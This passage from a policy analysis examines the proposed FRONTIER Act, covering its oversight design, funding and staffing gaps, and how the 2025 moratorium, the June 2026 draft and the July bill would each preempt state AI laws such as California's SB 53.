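In her September 1 appeal to the Energy and Commerce Committee, Trahan presented the bill as an urgently needed alternative to current federal governance, according to Whitford. Her co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was already pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted new rules on containing models. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23.

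Two federal actions from the preceding months suggest what she might have meant by "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". First, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of frontier models days before the June draft came out, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Then, on June 12, Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four House members, including Obernolte but not Trahan, asked the department to disclose its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

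The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to give reasons and defend them in court. But this limit depends on the reason for the restriction, so it might not apply if the Commerce Department restricted a model mainly to keep it from a foreign competitor.

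### Independence, expertise and staff

On paper, the FTC design is more independent of the president. The agency has five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms and need Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Under DSOSA, they would have chosen the bureau's director. The 2025 removals showed that this protection was fragile. If a president can dismiss commissioners at will, the FTC's advantage is much smaller, although its members must still vote on major decisions, while a single official can decide alone.

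The Under Secretary would have none of these protections. The bill's safeguards on emergency orders would make it harder for an administration to shut down a model for political reasons, but they would do little to make a reluctant administration act. The Secretary "may" issue an order after a verifier's warning but does not have to. The duty to hire a verifier would never begin if Commerce never licensed one.

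State attorneys general are the best protection against federal inaction, because they could still enforce safety frameworks and compliance audits. But states would opt in under the Under Secretary's regulations, and the bill permits but does not require the Under Secretary to write them. If the Under Secretary never did, states might have no clear way to get the reports or sue. Congress could fix this by letting a state opt in with a letter.

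Commerce starts with more relevant expertise than DSOSA's bureau, which was meant for social media. A child development scholar can't judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Commerce's CAISI already works on AI, though the LessWrong critique expressed doubt about its strength after Chris Fall and Paul Christiano left. The July bill would let expert panels advise on verifiers' licences, but the Under Secretary would also need permanent staff to read incident reports and question the verifiers' methods.

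The bill doesn't include a plan for hiring those people. The simplest fix would be to restore the June draft's funding and pay provisions. The draft's $100 million a year would still be small compared with the billions that each company in the top tier spends on AI.

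## Should federal rules override state AI laws?

Trahan's 2026 proposals would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, but would take away some of the states' power to write their own. In 2025, she fought a Republican plan that would have taken away far more of that power.

### The ten-year moratorium

In mid-May 2025, Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium on state AI laws into the House budget bill. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws aimed at AI models or automated decision systems. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force. At a subcommittee hearing on May 21, Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said the state protections it would block included rules that make companies disclose their use of AI, limits on election deepfakes, and safeguards for people whom software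 denies health care, housing or a job (Justin Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025).

At the same hearing, Trahan called the moratorium "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry" and said the winners would be the technology executives who had sat behind Donald Trump at his inauguration (*Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*, 2025). But she agreed with Republicans that a "patchwork of various state laws is not good for innovation", or for businesses and consumers. She objected that the ban would give Congress "another disincentive" to "act urgently".

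Supporters predicted the opposite. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that a moratorium would give innovators "some breathing space" while a national market developed. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Obernolte said that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that he would love it to be "months, not years", but he thought it would motivate everyone to negotiate.

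Trahan replied that Congress had already had its chance. Members of both parties had written a privacy bill in her committee, and she said Republican leaders killed it as soon as large technology companies lobbied against it. Her argument seems stronger, because a ban on state laws without federal rules gives companies most of what they want immediately, so they have little reason to accept rules later.

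The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Trump kept asking for "one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" one. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, concluded that overriding state laws would still take a bipartisan compromise (WLF, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before he persuaded Trahan. Bullock also wrote that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

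### The three-year ban in the June draft

The June draft would have overridden fewer state laws and set federal rules in exchange. No state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a rule "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to the clause quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The ban would have ended after three years.

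"Development" meant what a developer does to a model before deploying it. The definition's three examples were choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. States could still regulate everything after deployment.

Trahan defended this division in her Boston Globe op-ed. She credited California, New York and Illinois with acting against catastrophic risks, and Massachusetts with targeting harmful chatbots and AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. Her office says the draft would turn the best of the state development laws into a national standard, while states would keep "full power" over how people deploy and use AI in areas such as hiring, housing, health care and education. The division has some logic, because a company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so conflicting training rules would be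 hard to obey. A state can regulate how its own hospitals use the model without affecting hospitals elsewhere.

In an FAQ, Rep. Lori Trahan's office sorted state laws into those the draft would "federalize", "preempt" or "preserve". It listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those to be federalized. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In both cases the state could no longer enforce its own version.

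Similar federal duties with stronger audits would replace the frontier safety laws, while voluntary standards would replace part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. According to the FAQ, product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and consumer privacy would remain in place.

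Her office said the three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. Obernolte made a similar case for the moratorium, but the incentives were different. The draft's transparency rules would have expired along with the ban, so if Congress did nothing, companies would have faced the state laws again. That would have given companies a reason to support a renewal and their critics some bargaining power.

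### Objections from both sides

The House Democratic Commission on AI, which the party's leaders set up to develop policy, opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. The commission was preparing policies for a possible Democratic majority, which gave its members a reason to wait.

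Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Days before the draft came out, ARI began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" and said the draft turned the existing minimum of state protection into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

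Some of the sharpest criticism came from Trahan's own state, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. On June 17, a coalition that included Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local Indivisible chapters asked her to reconsider, arguing that regulators were already falling behind and that a three-year pause would be dangerous. State Senator Michael Moore and legislators from other states warned that the framework could gut Massachusetts consumer protections, including privacy laws.

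Moore's warning was partly right. The draft left general privacy laws in place, but Bullock thought it would almost certainly override some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. A state that wrote AI rules into its privacy law could therefore have lost those rules.

The day before the coalition wrote, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Their letter is strong evidence that the dispute was not simply partisan, although state legislators of any party have an interest in keeping their powers.

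Bullock called the draft's safety rules the best anyone had proposed in Congress, because a federal agency could write detailed regulations and license auditors in a way that Illinois could not. But he objected that the draft would stop states from responding with new laws between 2027 and 2029, when he expected AI to become more dangerous. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. He judged the draft worse than nothing as written, and recommended overriding only the state laws that the federal rules replaced.

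Other critics wanted less regulation. NetChoice had attacked the audits, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* lists opposition from parts of the industry among the reasons many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee. At the 2025 hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce had supported a moratorium and asked Congress not to rush. The June draft was unattractive to companies that share this view because it added federal duties and still allowed potentially thousands of state rules on the use of AI.

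Republicans also disagreed about protections for children. The draft contained none, and Obernolte wanted Congress to pass them separately, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations for 3 Years*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a competing framework with strict safeguards for children. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Houchin said the draft would preserve "the ability of states and parents to protect children". That would have depended on how courts interpreted the word "development".

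### The narrower July clause

The July bill dropped that word as the test. In the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in one of three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks;
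- the safety and security incidents they report to government.

States could still pass general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. This is close to the trade Bullock recommended. It also follows the advice of Obernolte's own task force, which, according to the statement Schrier read in 2025, urged Congress to be precise about the scope of any preemption.

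What the bill overrides still doesn't exactly match what it requires. It bars states from regulating a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which it no longer requires developers to report to Commerce. A state therefore couldn't require reports of these failures, even though the federal government wouldn't be collecting them. The limit on state incident rules also covers any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. By Steinhauser's test, the bill preempts more than it protects here, though Congress could fix this by using the same definition in both places.

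Audits have a similar gap. A laboratory with no revenue would not be subject to the federal audit, and a state could not order one either.

The bill also leaves unclear whether a state could forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with making a pathogen. Such a law would not be a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the bill's ban on state laws does not appear to apply to it. But the clause that protects state rules on use would not cover it either, because that clause excludes duties on developers about a model's release. A developer would probably argue in court that the state law conflicts with the federal system, and it is hard to predict who would win.

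The broad June ban would have ended after three years, but the July bill's narrow ban would last until Congress repealed it. That removes the deadline that Trahan's office had said would keep Congress engaged. If the federal disclosure rules turned out to be too weak in 2030, California could not strengthen them.

### Two state laws under the three texts

The first example is a hypothetical state law that forbids children's chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The second is SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

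| Text | Children's chatbot rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Draft, June 2026 | Uncertain; depends on whether developers must change the model's training | Unenforceable for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Enforceable | Rules on disclosure and incidents probably unenforceable, with no end date; whistleblower protections probably survive |

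The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing either law, because both single out AI. California passed SB 53 only after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, but the moratorium would have covered new laws as well as existing ones.

The June draft is harder to apply to the chatbot rule. A company might comply by adding a filter that checks each reply before a child sees it, which makes the rule look like one about use. But if filters missed too many harmful replies, the company might have to retrain the model, which is development. DLA Piper thought laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected. Bullock was less sure, citing Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates chatbot operators but which companies might be able to satisfy only through training.

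He based his doubt on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California said it was regulating sales, but the Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A court could treat a chatbot rule the same way if only developers could make the product comply. Trahan's office had listed chatbots among the subjects states could still regulate, so under this reading the draft would have taken away a power she said it preserved.

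The July bill removes most of the doubt. It protects state laws on harm that AI use causes to minors, and specifically lists age verification, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. Other state laws on AI use are exempt only if they put no duties on developers about training or release. The exception for minors has no such condition, so a state could apparently enforce the chatbot rule even if a company had to retrain its model to comply.

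SB 53 is an easier case under the June draft because the safety framework it requires governs how a company tests a model before release. Bullock and Trahan's office agreed that the federal rules would replace it. California's attorney general could have helped enforce the federal rules but not SB 53.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July bill's preemption clause "is aimed at" SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The text is less clear, because it bans only "new" obligations. If "new" means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, California might keep the parts of SB 53 that duplicate federal rules. If it means obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, SB 53 might remain fully in force. Developers would presumably argue that Congress intended neither reading, and her office's summary would support their argument. The drafters could avoid a lawsuit over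 the word by deleting or defining it.

A federal override would also leave some companies with no duty to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires one from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The July bill requires one only if the company has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the July bill.

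### After the revision

The narrower clause won some support outside Congress. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)". Americans for Responsible Innovation had said in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the June draft would freeze state protections for "kids, workers, and consumers". In July, it said the new bill was an improvement but still wanted changes.

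Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both texts, said that he supported the June draft "so we could develop a better bill" and that the process had worked, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The treatment of state laws is good evidence that it did. Bullock had predicted that most of the AI safety community and some child safety advocates would support the draft or become neutral if it preempted only the state laws it replaced. The July bill largely made that change, but the lack of a time limit on preemption gives people who expect stronger state laws a new reason to object.

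Support in Congress did not grow in the same way. The bill's six sponsors, three from each party, are the same members who released the June draft. In early September, the bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan.

The November midterms have probably made the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause harder to pass in its present form. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats retook the House, the party's own framework would probably replace Trahan's as the basis for federal rules, with fewer concessions on state laws. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. As of early December, Congress has only weeks to pass the bill. If both chambers don't pass it before January 3, 2027, when this Congress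 ends, Trahan and Obernolte will have to introduce it again.
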